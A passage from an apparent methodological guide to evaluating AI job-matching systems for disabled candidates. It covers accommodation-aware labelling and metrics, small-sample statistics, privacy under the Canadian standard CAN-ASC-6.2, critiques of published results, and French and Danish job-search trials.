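3. Ask disabled reviewers who know the relevant equipment or working arrangement whether it would let the candidate do those tasks in that workplace.
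4. Label each pair "qualified", "qualified with accommodation" or "not qualified". If a necessary fact is missing, leave the pair unlabelled and count it as unknown.
5. Record any claim of undue hardship separately, with the evidence for it, so that an employer's unsupported objection does not become a "not qualified" label.
6. Keep unresolved disagreements and calculate the scores under each reviewer's label.

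The procedure needs both job experts and disabled reviewers, because job experts may not know what current assistive technology can do, and disabled reviewers may not know details of the job such as when the office is busiest. Accessibility Standards Canada's *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (CAN-ASC-6.2:2025), a voluntary national standard, requires organizations that follow it to have disabled people or disability organizations test an AI system's accessibility before use, and to pay them fairly. An evaluator could recruit reviewers in the same way, although the standard does not prescribe this relabelling.

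When a score uses graded labels, "qualified" and "qualified with accommodation" should have the same gain, because the second label exists only so that the evaluator can count candidates who need accommodation separately.

### Three measures of matching

Accommodation recall at k = people qualified with accommodation in the top k ÷ all people qualified with accommodation

Unmet-need rate = recommended jobs that cannot meet a stated need ÷ all recommended jobs

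Wrongful-filter rate = suitable jobs removed by the filters ÷ all suitable jobs

All three measures are constructed here from ordinary recall and error rates. CAN-ASC-6.2 requires separate performance results for disabled people but gives no formulas.

The first measure is for software that shows candidates to recruiters. Suppose the test set has ten office vacancies with 60 candidates each, and recruiters read the first 20 applications for each vacancy.

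| Label | Candidates | In the top 20 | Recall at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 100 | 80 | 0.80 |
| Qualified with accommodation | 20 | 12 | 0.60 |
| Both groups of suitable people | 120 | 92 | 0.77 |
| Not qualified | 480 | 108 | – |

The overall recall of 0.77 is close to the recall for candidates who need no accommodation, because they make up five-sixths of the suitable candidates. Even if the software had found none of the 20 who need accommodation, overall recall would still be 0.67.

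The other two measures are for software that shows jobs to seekers. Suppose a deaf job seeker wants office work that doesn't depend on voice calls, or where a text-based alternative is possible. The job site has 60 vacancies that suit the person's skills. Reviewers find that 40 of these can meet the need and 20 cannot, because calls are essential and no reasonable accommodation would work. The advertisements mention a telephone in 14 of the 40 suitable jobs and 16 of the 20 unsuitable ones. The site could recommend all 60 jobs or apply one of two filters:

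| Filter | Jobs recommended | Unmet-need rate | Wrongful-filter rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 20 ÷ 60 = 33% | 0 ÷ 40 = 0% |
| Remove every job that mentions a telephone | 30 | 4 ÷ 30 = 13% | 14 ÷ 40 = 35% |
| Remove the 12 jobs where a check has confirmed that the need can't be met | 48 | 8 ÷ 48 = 17% | 0 ÷ 40 = 0% |

The telephone filter has the lowest unmet-need rate, but it hides more than a third of the jobs that the seeker could do. A developer who reported only the unmet-need rate would choose this filter. The third filter is nearly as good on that measure and hides no suitable jobs, but someone has to contact employers and check their answers, because an employer who replies "we can't do that" may never have looked into it.

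Real data will also contain jobs where nobody knows whether the employer can meet the need. If two of ten recommended jobs cannot meet it and two more are unknown, the unmet-need rate is between 20% and 40%. The evaluator should publish both figures, because otherwise a site could improve its score by collecting less information.

### Measuring the hiring process

A good ranking doesn't help a candidate who can't finish the test, so the evaluator also needs to measure the application process. The simplest measure is the share of people using assistive technology who finish an application or test after starting it, compared with the share of everyone else. A website usually can't tell who is using a screen reader, so the evaluator needs volunteers or paid testers to get this figure. They should work without the evaluator's help and report any workaround, because a test isn't accessible if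 someone can finish it only by photographing the screen.

Many employers already count the accommodation requests they grant. *Disability, Job Satisfaction, and Workplace Accommodations* (2026), a study of the healthcare industry, found that disabled employees were about as likely as their colleagues to have a request granted, with no statistically significant gap. It also cites earlier research across occupations in which employers granted about 81.5% of requests from both groups. These figures describe employees, so they are only a rough benchmark for job applicants.

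In the same earlier research, 95% of requests came from people without disabilities, because they are most of the workforce. An overall grant rate can therefore hide how an employer treats disabled people. If an employer grants 80 of 95 requests from nondisabled people and 1 of 5 from disabled people, the overall rate is still 81%. The grant rate also leaves out people who didn't know they could ask.

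Timing matters more for applicants than for most employees, because a test may close within days. The Department of the Air Force's *Reasonable Accommodation Information Reporting Form* records separate dates for the request, the decision and the delivery of the accommodation, so an evaluator can distinguish slow decisions from slow deliveries. OPM's *Reasonable Accommodation* (2026), the policy of the US government's personnel office, counts calendar days, which is how an applicant experiences the wait. Under CSOSA's *Reasonable Accommodation* (2021), the policy of a federal agency that supervises offenders in Washington, DC, staff must expedite requests for accommodations needed to apply for a job.

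The share of accommodations delivered before the candidate's deadline is a better measure than the average delivery time. If half of the accommodations arrive in two days and half in twelve, the average is seven days, but a candidate whose test closes after a week has only an even chance of getting help in time.

| Process measure | Calculation | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Completion with assistive technology | People who finished ÷ people who started | Constructed here |
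| Requests granted | Requests granted ÷ requests made | *Disability, Job Satisfaction, and Workplace Accommodations* |
| Time taken | Days from request to decision, and from decision to delivery | Constructed here from the dates on the Department of the Air Force form |
| Delivery on time | Accommodations in place before the deadline ÷ requests granted | Constructed here |
| Use of the non-automated route | Applicants who chose it ÷ all applicants | Constructed here from a route that Accessibility Standards Canada requires |

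The last measure is hard to interpret alone. If 3 of 400 applicants ask for a person to make the decision, the other 397 may be content with the software, or they may have missed a link at the bottom of a page. A short survey of applicants can show whether they knew about the option. The evaluator should also compare waiting times and success rates between human and software decisions.

### What 20 people can show

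In the worked example, the software found 12 of the 20 people who were qualified with accommodation. The Wilson interval for a proportion p among n people is:

[p + z² ÷ 2n ± z × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)] ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

With p = 0.60, n = 20 and z = 1.96, the 95% interval runs from 0.39 to 0.78. The software could therefore be missing most of these people or finding them nearly as often as it finds people who need no accommodation. The two-proportion test comparing 0.60 with 0.80 gives z = 1.93, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. The difference is large enough to investigate but too uncertain to establish that the software treats the groups differently. Estimating the rate to within five percentage points would require about 370 such people.

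The evaluator could pool results over time. Four quarters with the same result would give 48 of 80, and the interval would narrow to between 0.49 and 0.70. This works only if the software and the mix of vacancies stay much the same. If the developer released a new version in March, some of the pooled results would describe the old version. Someone who applies every quarter also adds less information than four different people would.

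Pooling over time still gives one average for many needs. Suppose each of the 20 people has one main need:

| Need | Suitable people | In the top 20 | Recall | Partially pooled recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen-reader-compatible software | 5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| Text instead of voice calls | 6 | 5 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Quiet workspace | 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Flexible hours | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.57 |

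*Partial pooling* moves each group's result towards the overall average, with the smallest groups moving furthest. The last column uses a simple version:

Estimate = (people found + m × overall recall) ÷ (people in the group + m)

Here overall recall is 0.60, and m is 10, which gives the average as much weight as ten extra people. In practice, a statistical model would estimate m from how much the groups differ. Partial pooling prevents an evaluator from drawing strong conclusions from one or two people, and it usually gives more accurate estimates across many groups.

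Partial pooling is risky here because it treats the groups as broadly similar, while an inaccessible test can make one group very different. The group most unlike the others may be the one with the real problem. The matching system missed four of the five people who needed screen-reader-compatible software, but partial pooling raises their estimated recall from 0.20 to 0.47, which looks mediocre instead of alarming. An evaluator who uses partial pooling should therefore publish the original counts beside the estimates.

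An evaluator can build a test set instead of waiting for enough real applicants. For example, the evaluator could write 200 profiles that require screen-reader-compatible software and pair them with vacancies whose facts are known. For its Canadian project *Optimizing Diversity with Disability*, the Inclusive Design Research Centre planned a combined dataset for training and testing software that matches resumes with jobs, and later extended the project to filters in LinkedIn's recruiting product. With constructed profiles, an evaluator can include rare combinations of needs and run the same cases on every new version of the system. But 200 profiles written from one template are closer to one case than to 200, and their results don't estimate how often real applicants have trouble.

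The evaluator can also review individual cases, tracing each of the eight missed people through retrieval, filters and ranking. Suppose the four people who needed screen-reader-compatible software all failed the online filing test, and a tester confirms that the answer buttons don't work with a screen reader. This establishes the fault without statistics, and the developer can repair it that week. Case review can't estimate how common a problem is. Reviewers may also find a plausible explanation for a miss that was due to chance, so they should trace some of the people the software found as well.

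Case review and a purpose-built test set are the best choices before a release, because they can find faults while few real applicants are affected. After the release, results pooled over time show whether a repair has worked.

### Disclosure and data protection

All of these measures require some people to say what accommodations they need, but a US employer generally can't ask about disability before making a job offer. An independent evaluator can instead recruit volunteers for a test set, explain how their data will be used, and give the employer only the results. A job site can invite job seekers to enter their needs so it can find them suitable workplaces, which gives them a reason to answer.

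Some people will skip the question, and the evaluator should not count them as having no needs. Suppose 10 suitable people who skipped it also need an accommodation. Accommodation recall would be 22 ÷ 30 = 0.73 if the software found all of them and 12 ÷ 30 = 0.40 if it found none. The evaluator doesn't know the actual number, but can repeat the calculation with several plausible numbers to see how much the conclusion depends on the missing answers.

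Small groups also create a privacy problem. If an office publishes a recall of zero for its only applicant who uses a braille display, colleagues may work out who was rejected. CAN-ASC-6.2 warns that disability data are often distinctive enough to identify a person, calls for stronger protection, and requires anonymization that prevents re-identification. That requirement conflicts with publishing detailed results for every need. One compromise is to publish broad categories and descriptions of the faults, and to show the detailed counts to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement.

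The standard also lets disabled people withdraw consent to any use of their data at any time, without negative consequences. The evaluator therefore needs a way to remove someone from the test set. After removing someone, the evaluator should rescore both the old and new versions of the software on the remaining people. Otherwise, the change in the sample could be mistaken for a change in quality.

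The most serious risk is that disability data collected for an evaluation will reach the software that ranks candidates for recruiters. The language models that Kamruzzaman and Kim tested favored candidates without disabilities when the input included answers to a disclosure question. The evaluator should store accommodation needs separately and run a paired test in which only the stored need changes, and the recruiter's ranking should stay exactly the same. The developer can still train the ranking model on corrected labels, so that it ranks people who are qualified with accommodation highly without using data about their needs. The people whose records are used for this training should not also be in the test set.

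Keeping sensitive data out is necessary but does not make the ranking fair. De Ruijt and Bhulai found that studies of job recommenders rarely discussed fairness, and that many of those that did wrongly assumed that removing the sensitive attribute was enough. OCAD University's *Trust Meter Technical Specification* (2026), which gives guidance on AI decisions about people in unusual circumstances, explains that other data can stand in for the removed attribute. For instance, frequent gaps in employment may affect the ranking of someone who has never disclosed a disability.

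A recommender for job seekers, by contrast, has to use their stated needs to avoid recommending unsuitable workplaces. It can first match jobs on skills alone, then check whether the workplace conditions meet the seeker's needs. Only the seeker should see the outcome of that check.

### What the Canadian standard requires

The requirements in CAN-ASC-6.2 bind only organizations that adopt the standard or that a law requires to follow it. These organizations must assess and report an AI system's performance with separate results for disabled people. They must also monitor how AI-assisted decisions affect disabled people, and keep a public registry of harms, contested decisions and reported barriers. Before buying a system, they must have neutral experts verify that it meets the accessibility and equity criteria. If it later stops meeting them, they must stop using it until they have fixed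 the problem.

The standard sets no minimum recall or maximum error rate. It calls for organizations to work with national disability organizations and experts to set thresholds for unacceptable risk. According to its introduction, technically precise requirements would not suit the diversity of disabled people or keep up with changes in AI. This makes the standard adaptable, but two vendors could both report separate results using measures that can't be compared.

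In this standard, *statistical discrimination* means the harm that statistical reasoning does to people who are far from the average in the data. The standard distinguishes this from bias in the data and maintains that proportional representation cannot solve it. Suppose 1,000 people in a hiring dataset have long career gaps. Of these, 950 have weak current skills, while the other 50 stopped work for medical treatment and kept their skills up to date. Software that uses only the gap will be right 95% of the time if it rejects all 1,000. Even if the data represents the 50 perfectly, ten times as much data in the same proportions would lead to the same rule.

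In this example, the software could do better with other evidence of current skills, such as a recent work sample. So technical improvements may still be useful under this definition, but adding more people in the same proportions may not help if the software lacks the information that distinguishes them.

The standard's main remedy is to give disabled people a choice about AI-assisted decisions. Organizations must not subject them to such decisions without their informed consent, their understanding and access to an *equivalent alternative*, defined as equivalent in availability, timeliness, cost and convenience. A person can request a decision made without AI, or one made with AI that a human directly oversees and verifies. The organization must also keep staff with the expertise to make these decisions fairly.

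An evaluator can check whether the alternative is equivalent. If the software replies in two days and a human decision takes three weeks, the job may be gone before a candidate who chooses the human gets an answer. An interview that requires a 40-mile journey is also not equivalent when everyone else can answer at home. One clause requires only "reasonable timeliness", which is weaker than the definition, so the evaluator should state which of the two the result satisfies.

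### Matching systems built for disabled job seekers

Some matching services are designed for disabled people. The American Foundation for the Blind's *Our Ability Skills Based Job Matching for People with Disabilities* describes a US site where a job seeker uploads a resume and answers ten questions, none of them about disability. Zero Project's *An online accessible skills-driven job platform* says the service, called Jobs Ability, matches people on their skills and abilities. Not asking about disability protects privacy and avoids penalizing someone for disclosing one. But skills alone cannot identify which workplaces would meet a person's needs, so such a site could score high on precision and still have a high unmet-need rate.

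*A Production-Ready Machine Learning System for Inclusive Employment* (Kuznetsov, Melchiori and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses disability data directly. It is for public job centres in Italy's Veneto region, where staff may spend 30 to 60 minutes evaluating one candidate. Italian law sets hiring quotas for disabled workers. The system recommends companies, explains its scores and lets staff override them. The paper reports an F1 of 0.901 for the best model.

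The F1 score does not come from people whom companies hired or rejected. The test used synthetic data, and a follow-up, *Privacy-preserving federated learning for multi-regional disability employment matching* (Kuznetsov, Melchiori and colleagues, 2026), explains how the labels were made. A program paired 1,000 candidates with 500 companies and gave each pair a compatibility score:

Compatibility = 40% skills and role + 30% attitude + 20% distance + 10% company factors

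"Attitude" is a rating of how ready the candidate is for employment, and the company factors include remote work. A pair that scored above 0.6 could receive a positive label, with a probability that depended on its score. The models then learned to predict these labels from data on the same candidates and companies. The follow-up acknowledges that this is circular, because F1 partly measures how well a model recovered the rule that produced the labels.

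Even as a test of recovering the rule, 0.901 is less impressive than it looks. The follow-up lists 17% of the pairs as positive, but its other published results imply a much higher share. The best model had an accuracy of 0.829, a precision of 0.821 and a recall of 0.999. If p is the share of positive pairs, its errors are:

False matches + missed matches = 0.999p × (0.179 ÷ 0.821) + 0.001p ≈ 0.219p

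An accuracy of 0.829 means these errors make up 0.171 of all pairs, so p, the share of pairs that are true matches, is about 0.78. A program that called every pair a match would have a precision of 0.78, a recall of 1 and an F1 of about 0.88. The trained model's F1 is only about 0.02 higher. By the same figures, the model accepted about 95% of all pairs and rejected only about 22% of the bad ones, so it would give a counsellor little help in narrowing the choice.

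The area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen match scores higher than a randomly chosen non-match, is more informative. Guessing would score 0.5, and the best model scored 0.71. The random element in the labels prevents a perfect score of 1. The 0.71 shows that the model learned something about the rule, but not that the rule picks good jobs.

A higher score would not show whether the system handles accommodation either. The published formula raises the score for general features such as remote work, but does not check whether a company could meet a particular candidate's need. Its skills component compares text about work the candidate should avoid with the company's description, but does not consider whether new equipment would make that work possible. The follow-up also simulated the candidates' disability types and acknowledges that it included no formal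 fairness audit by group.

Kuznetsov and colleagues asked job-centre staff to compare the software's recommendations with manual matches, which is better evidence than the synthetic score, but they give no rate of agreement. They acknowledge that most of the design advice came from employment professionals, with little direct input from disabled job seekers or employers. The speed tests are more useful, since they show that the software can score a pair in under a tenth of a second. According to the follow-up, a pilot at partner job centres was just beginning. Relabelling even 100 real pairs from that pilot would reveal more about accommodation than the 500,000 synthetic pairs.

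### Can an average protect an outlier?

CAN-ASC-6.2 predicts that disabled people will remain outliers even when the data represent them fully. OCAD University adds that aggregate scores reward software for doing well on common cases, because those cases contribute most to the total. Accommodation recall is also an aggregate, so a system could raise it from 0.60 to 0.95 and still miss a deafblind applicant who uses a braille display, because no test set included anyone like them. Dividing the results into narrower groups eventually leaves one person in each, and a recall of 0 or 1 for one person only describes what happened to that person.

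This is a good reason not to use a group score to justify a decision about an individual, but a weaker argument against measuring at all. Without accommodation recall, the developer in the worked example would have seen an overall figure of 0.77 and had no reason to look for the broken test. Repairing the test helps everyone who takes it, including people who don't know they have the right to request another route or are unwilling to ask. CAN-ASC-6.2 requires both separate results and individual alternatives.

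The specification recommends software that detects when a case differs substantially from the training examples and sends it to a human reviewer. This can help someone with an unusual career, but it will miss some people the system treats badly. A blind applicant may have an ordinary resume and a low test score, which the software can't distinguish from a typical weak application. Sending more cases to reviewers can also delay applicants whose lives are least typical, so the evaluator should measure how long they wait.

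Human review needs testing too. OCAD University acknowledges that people may be biased against unusual cases, and that reviewers pay less attention when errors are rare. It suggests occasionally giving reviewers invented cases with known correct answers, without telling them which ones are invented. For the clerk's job, one could be a deaf candidate whom the software rejected for lack of telephone experience. If most reviewers approve the rejection, they are repeating the software's mistake.

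## Following matches to applications, hires and retention

A system can rank qualified people highly without getting any more of them into work. The archive assistant may see the clerk's job at the top of a list and not want it, or may apply and lose to someone else. Zhao and Wei argue that a gain on stored data is evidence about the task scored but doesn't prove that hiring improved. To show that it did, an evaluator has to follow people after they see the list.

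*A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* reports two trials of this kind with the French public employment service. The researchers had already tested some of the same systems offline, so the trials also show how well an offline score predicts behaviour.

### What a recommended job is worth

The researchers begin with a model of job search. In the model, a vacancy's value depends on its *utility*, meaning how much the person would benefit from having the job, and on the chance that an application will succeed. Applying takes effort and rejection is unpleasant, so a job with a poor chance of success has to be more attractive to be worth an application:

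Lowest acceptable utility = value of continuing to search − cost of rejection + (cost of applying + cost of rejection) ÷ chance of being hired

If the two costs add up to 1 unit, the last term is 10 units when the chance is 10% and 50 units when it is 2%. The *surplus* is the job's utility minus this minimum. A person applies if the surplus is positive after including their personal tastes, which the software cannot measure.

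The value of showing someone a vacancy is its *expected surplus*:

Expected surplus = p × a × average surplus when the person applies

Here a is the chance that the person applies after seeing the vacancy, and p is the chance of being hired after applying. If tastes follow a logistic distribution, a common assumption in models of choice, this simplifies (apart from a constant factor) to:

Expected surplus = p × [−ln(1 − a)]

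Suppose a job site could show the archive assistant either of two jobs:

| | Museum archivist | Records clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of applying (a) | 30% | 15% |
| Chance of being hired after applying (p) | 2% | 10% |
| Expected surplus | 0.02 × 0.357 = 0.0071 | 0.10 × 0.163 = 0.0163 |

Software trained to predict applications would rank the museum job first, even though the clerk's job has more than twice the expected surplus. An application shows only that a job seemed worth trying for, and people will apply for an attractive job even when they have little chance of getting it.

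Ranking by p × a, the chance of both applying and being hired, would also put the clerk's job first. It differs from ranking by expected surplus only when people apply often, because expected surplus gives extra weight to jobs that people like a lot. In the French trials, people applied to fewer than 1% of the recommended vacancies, so p × a worked nearly as well as the full formula.

The model covers only the welfare of job seekers and leaves out competition between them. It also assumes that people know their chances. A deaf job seeker who wrongly expects a rejection because an advertisement mentions the telephone will apply too rarely, and the formula will then undervalue the job for that person.

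### The offline test

The employment service already had an algorithm that compares a person's stated search criteria with each vacancy. The researchers built a simplified version, with two-thirds of the weight on occupation and skills and the rest on factors such as distance, pay and working hours. They used this *search-criteria ranking* as a proxy for utility and their *hiring predictor*, a neural network trained on past hires, as a proxy for the chance of success. The two rankings differed widely. Among about 18,900 transport and logistics vacancies, the one the hiring predictor ranked first for a person was, on average, 2,027th in the search-criteria ranking.

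The offline test used people in the Rhône-Alpes region who found jobs in the last weeks of 2019. Recall at 100 was the share whose new job ranked in the top 100.

| System | Recall at 100 |
|---|---|
| Search criteria with the service's fixed weights | About 5% |
| The same criteria with weights learned from data | Under 20% |
| Hiring predictor (neural network) | About 57.5% |

A fourth system, which combined several models and used extra variables such as distance to the workplace, did better still. But it took about 10 seconds to produce one person's list, compared with 0.07 seconds for the neural network.

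### Two trials with job seekers

In March 2022, the researchers emailed 102,314 job seekers, and 18,947 of them opened a list of ten recommended vacancies. The researchers randomly assigned whether each list came from the search criteria, the hiring predictor or one of three mixtures. To make a mixture, the software pooled vacancies that ranked highly on either system, kept the top quarter, half or three-quarters according to the hiring predictor, and reordered those by search criteria.

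With the search-criteria ranking, people clicked on about 4.2% of the vacancies and applied to about 0.45%. The hiring predictor raised clicks by 0.46 percentage points and applications by 0.07 points, though the evidence for the gain in applications is weak. The half-and-half mixture had the highest ratings and the most clicks, 0.64 points above the search criteria. Its lead over the hiring predictor was smaller than the margin of error, so the trial is clearer evidence for adding hiring predictions to search criteria than for any particular mixture. Only three people in the trial were hired for a recommended job.

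The second trial, in June 2023, invited 150,000 people and enrolled 30,973. It kept the two original systems and added four:

- An *application predictor*, trained on past applications.
- A *combined predictor* of hires, which also used the search criteria and the predicted applications.
- A new mixture, which reordered the combined predictor's best vacancies by search criteria.
- A second hiring predictor, which used decision trees instead of a neural network.

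The table shows clicks and applications as differences from the search-criteria ranking, because the published baseline rates vary between tables. The group sizes and numbers of hires are estimates calculated from the published rates.

| System | People | Extra clicks per 1,000 vacancies shown | Extra applications per 1,000 | Hires | Expected surplus, as a share of the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
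| Search criteria | 2,100 | – | – | 1 | 24% |
| Hiring predictor, neural network | 2,100 | 7.5 | 0.9 (not significant) | 1 | 63% |
| Hiring predictor, decision trees | 2,100 | 10.0 | 2.2 | 3 | 61% |
| New mixture | 8,300 | 11.4 | 2.2 | 13 | 73% |
| Application predictor | 8,300 | 12.8 | 3.8 | 10 | 83% |
| Combined predictor | 8,300 | 11.7 | 2.9 | 4 | 91% |

The application predictor and the combined predictor produced about twice as many applications as the search criteria. A developer who counted applications would choose the application predictor, while one who used expected surplus would choose the combined predictor. Choosing the application predictor would have sacrificed only a modest amount of value in this setting.

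The last column is an estimate from the model. The researchers used half of the participants to estimate the chances of applying and of being hired, calculated each system's average surplus in the other half, and repeated this with 500 random splits. The trial had 1,752 applications, which is enough to estimate the chance of applying reasonably well. But it had only about 32 hires, or about 16 in each half, so the estimates of p, the chance of being hired, are much less reliable. The combined predictor has the highest modelled value but produced only 4 hires, compared with 13 for the new mixture in a group of the same size. This difference could be partly luck, but the actual hires don't confirm the model's ranking.

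The paper reports that the new mixture's hiring rate was roughly three times that of the search criteria, but the difference was only weakly significant, and the search-criteria group had a single hire. The text gives that group's rate as 0.42 hires per 1,000 vacancies shown, but the table gives 0.42 per 10,000, which fits the other figures.

### How well recall predicted behaviour

In the offline test, the neural network's recall was more than 11 times that of the search criteria. In the first trial, it raised clicks by about 11% and applications by perhaps 16%. In the second, it raised clicks about as much but had no clear effect on applications. The offline test correctly identified the better system but was a poor guide to how much better it was.

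One reason is that recall at 100 counts only people who found work, and only the job each one took. A list without that job scores zero even if it contains ten others the person would have liked. The trial participants also saw ten vacancies, not 100, and many of them would not find work soon whatever the list contained. Using recall at 10 would make the comparison closer, but records of past hires still cannot show how people will react to jobs they never saw.

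Neither trial had a control group without recommendations, so the results compare recommenders with one another and don't show that any of them helped people find work. Someone who applied for a recommended job might have found it anyway, or might have spent the same hour applying for a better one. The participants were the roughly one in five job seekers who opened a single email, and they may have been keener or more comfortable online than the rest. The researchers describe the trials as tests for improving the design, not as estimates of the effect on employment.

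### Designing an outcome test

To find out whether a system gets more people into work, an evaluator must first decide whom or what to randomize. Assigning individual job seekers is simplest, and it suits a small trial in which participants rarely compete for the same jobs. For a recruiter's tool, assigning whole vacancies or recruiters is usually better, because a recruiter who uses both the old and new systems for one vacancy may find a candidate through the new one and contact them through the old one.

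The choice also determines which effect the trial measures. *Better Together* (2025) describes two experiments on AI interviews. In one, every candidate took the AI interview, but only some recruiters saw the resulting report, so the comparison isolates the value of the information. In the other, the researchers assigned applicants to a process with or without an AI interview. That comparison includes the effect of candidates dropping out at the interview, which matters if some left because it was inaccessible. In both experiments, the hiring managers did not know which group each candidate was in, so their opinion of AI could not affect the results.

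The control group should get whatever people would have without the new system, such as the existing job site. The results should include everyone in their assigned group, even those who ignore the emailed list of recommended jobs, but this dilutes the effect. If a fifth of people open the email and the list raises their employment rate by 2 percentage points, the whole group's rate rises by only 0.4 points, and detecting that takes about 25 times as many people as detecting a 2-point rise. The evaluator can avoid this dilution by sending everyone the same email and assigning people only when they open it, some to recommendations and some to the ordinary search page.

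Rare outcomes need large samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about:

n = 7.84 × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The rates in the first two rows below are similar to those of the search-criteria group in the second French trial, but they are per person instead of per vacancy. The other rates are invented.

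| Outcome | Rate with one system | Rate with the other | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied for a recommended job | 2.5% | 5% | 900 |
| Hired for a recommended job | 0.04% | 0.08% | 59,000 |
| In any job after six months | 40% | 42% | 9,500 |
| In any job after six months | 40% | 41% | 38,000 |

Employment in any job is a better outcome to measure than hiring into a recommended job. Studying it requires fewer participants in this setting, and it doesn't count a job as a gain if the person would have found an equally good one elsewhere. But it requires data from outside the matching system. The French researchers added employers' official declarations of new hires to caseworkers' records, because the service often doesn't learn of jobs that people find by other means.

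The evaluator should record outcomes in the order they happen: responses, interviews, hires, pay and retention. The early ones show where a system stops helping. For example, if responses rise but interviews don't, the software may be sending people to employers who don't want them.

Pay and retention need a particular precaution, because only people who were hired have them. Suppose each group has 1,000 job seekers:

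| | Control | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Hired | 400 | 450 |
| Still in the job after a year | 280 | 300 |
| Retention among those hired | 70% | 67% |
| Hired and still in the job, out of everyone | 28% | 30% |

Retention among those hired is lower under the new system, possibly because it helped 50 people who would otherwise have stayed unemployed, some of whom had less stable prospects. Random assignment made the two full groups of 1,000 comparable, but not the 400 and 450 people who were hired. The last row compares the full groups and shows a gain, although a trial of this size could not distinguish it from chance. Pay should also be compared across the full groups, counting people without a job as earning zero.

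### Following disabled candidates after they are hired

The evaluator should report results by group at every stage, because a system could increase interviews equally for everyone but increase hires only for nondisabled people. For candidates who need an accommodation, the evaluator should also record whether they asked for one, whether the employer agreed, and whether it was in place for the interview, on the first day and at each later check.

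Without those dates, retention figures can put the blame on the match. Suppose an employer hires 20 people who asked for an accommodation, and 11 of them (55%) are still there after a year, compared with 80% of other new employees. It might look as though the software recommended people who were unsuited to the work. The follow-up records show something else:

| Accommodation | Hired | Still in the job after a year |
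|---|---|---|
| In place on the first day | 12 | 9 (75%) |
| Late or never provided | 8 | 2 (25%) |

With only 20 people and no random assignment, this doesn't prove that the delays caused people to leave. Managers who arrange equipment promptly may also be better managers in other ways. But the pattern gives the employer good reason to investigate the delays, and not to use those departures as evidence about who is qualified.

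Fabris and colleagues explain that data on staff turnover often go back into hiring systems, so decisions at one stage shape the data for the others. If the six people who left after a late or missing accommodation are labeled as bad hires in the next training set, the software may learn to rank people like them lower.

### When everyone gets the same good advice

A list of jobs can suit each person who reads it but still lead to a poor result for the group. Suppose 100 people want office work and there are 20 vacancies, each for one person. One system shows everyone the same five best vacancies. Another also shows each person five vacancies but spreads them out so that every vacancy appears on 25 lists, though one job on each list is a slightly poor fit.

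| | Same five for everyone | Spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Precision at 5 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Lists on which each recommended vacancy appears | 100 | 25 |
| Most people who can be hired | 5 | 20 |

The system that leaves at least 15 vacancies unfilled scores higher on precision. *ReCon* (Mashayekhi and Lijffijt, 2023) calls this problem *congestion*, where the software recommends some vacancies much more often than others, although an employer typically hires only one person for each.

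One simple way to measure it comes from the study of market concentration:

Effective number of vacancies = 1 ÷ (sum of the squares of each vacancy's share of all recommendations)

In the first system, five vacancies each get a fifth of the recommendations, so the effective number is 1 ÷ (5 × 0.04) = 5. In the second, it is 1 ÷ (20 × 0.0025) = 20. An evaluator can report the effective number next to precision or nDCG. A warehouse hiring 30 people should appear on more lists than an office hiring one, so each opening should count separately when a vacancy has several.

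Congestion does harm only if enough people apply to the jobs on their lists. At the application rates estimated for the second French trial, a vacancy that appeared on 1,000 lists would attract two or three applications with the search-criteria ranking and about seven with the application predictor. Few employers would find that too many. The risk grows as recommendations become more persuasive, so a small trial of a weak recommender provides little evidence about it.

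*ReCon* reduces congestion by using *optimal transport*, a mathematical method for finding the best overall way to distribute one set of things among another, to spread vacancies over job seekers while trying to keep each match good. Mashayekhi and Lijffijt report good results for both congestion and nDCG on two real datasets. These offline tests show that software can spread vacancies more evenly across job seekers' lists, but they don't measure whether more people would find work.

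### Evidence from Denmark

The best evidence that congestion affects earnings comes from a Danish trial reported in *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice* (Altmann, Glenny and colleagues, 2023). The trial covered all of the country's roughly 92,000 recipients of unemployment benefit. Recipients had to log in to the public job site at least once a week, so the researchers could reach nearly all of them.

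One group of job seekers saw the number of nearby vacancies in their chosen occupations. A second group saw up to three alternative occupations, based on the moves that unemployed people with similar backgrounds had recently made. A third group saw both, and a control group saw only general information about the site. Although the advice covered occupations rather than individual vacancies, it could still send similar people to the same employers.

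The researchers randomly set the share of job seekers in each region who would get advice, then randomly chose the individuals within each region. This let them compare people who received the same advice in regions where few others had it and in regions where most others did.

Where fewer than half of job seekers received advice, either kind alone raised recipients' hours and earnings by 8.5% to 9.5% over the following year. Where more than three-quarters received it, recipients' hours and earnings were about the same as the control group's. Application records suggest this was because advised job seekers in the regions with the most advice competed more with one another for the occupations they applied to. Job seekers without advice were not harmed and may have benefited slightly, since some of their competitors had applied elsewhere.

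An analysis that ignored these differences between regions found only small effects, which would have hidden both the benefit and its disappearance. A pilot limited to a tenth of job seekers would have wrongly suggested that the service should give the advice to everyone.

Competition can also harm the control group. Gautier, Muller and colleagues, in *Estimating Equilibrium Effects of Job Search Assistance*, examined a different Danish programme for unemployed people. In the regions where it ran, people who were not in the programme found jobs more slowly after it began, relative to workers in other regions. This makes an ordinary trial look too good, as an invented example shows:

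| | In work after six months |
|---|---|
| Participants | 45% |
| Control group in the same region | 40% |
| Similar people in regions without the programme | 43% |

The usual comparison, between participants and the control group, gives an employment gain of 5 percentage points. Compared with job seekers in the other regions, participants gained 2 points and the control group lost 3. If half of the job seekers took part, employment in the region fell from 43% to 42.5%. Gautier and colleagues used a model of the labour market to estimate that expanding the real programme would reduce welfare, although a standard cost-benefit analysis would show an increase.

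Varying the share of people treated in each region can detect both problems, but it needs a larger trial because people in the same region share a local economy. The sample must be about 1 + (m − 1) × r times as large as in a trial that randomizes individuals, where m is the number of people in each region and r is the correlation between their outcomes. With 500 people per region and a correlation of only 0.01, that is about six times as many people. Adding regions helps more than adding people to the existing ones.

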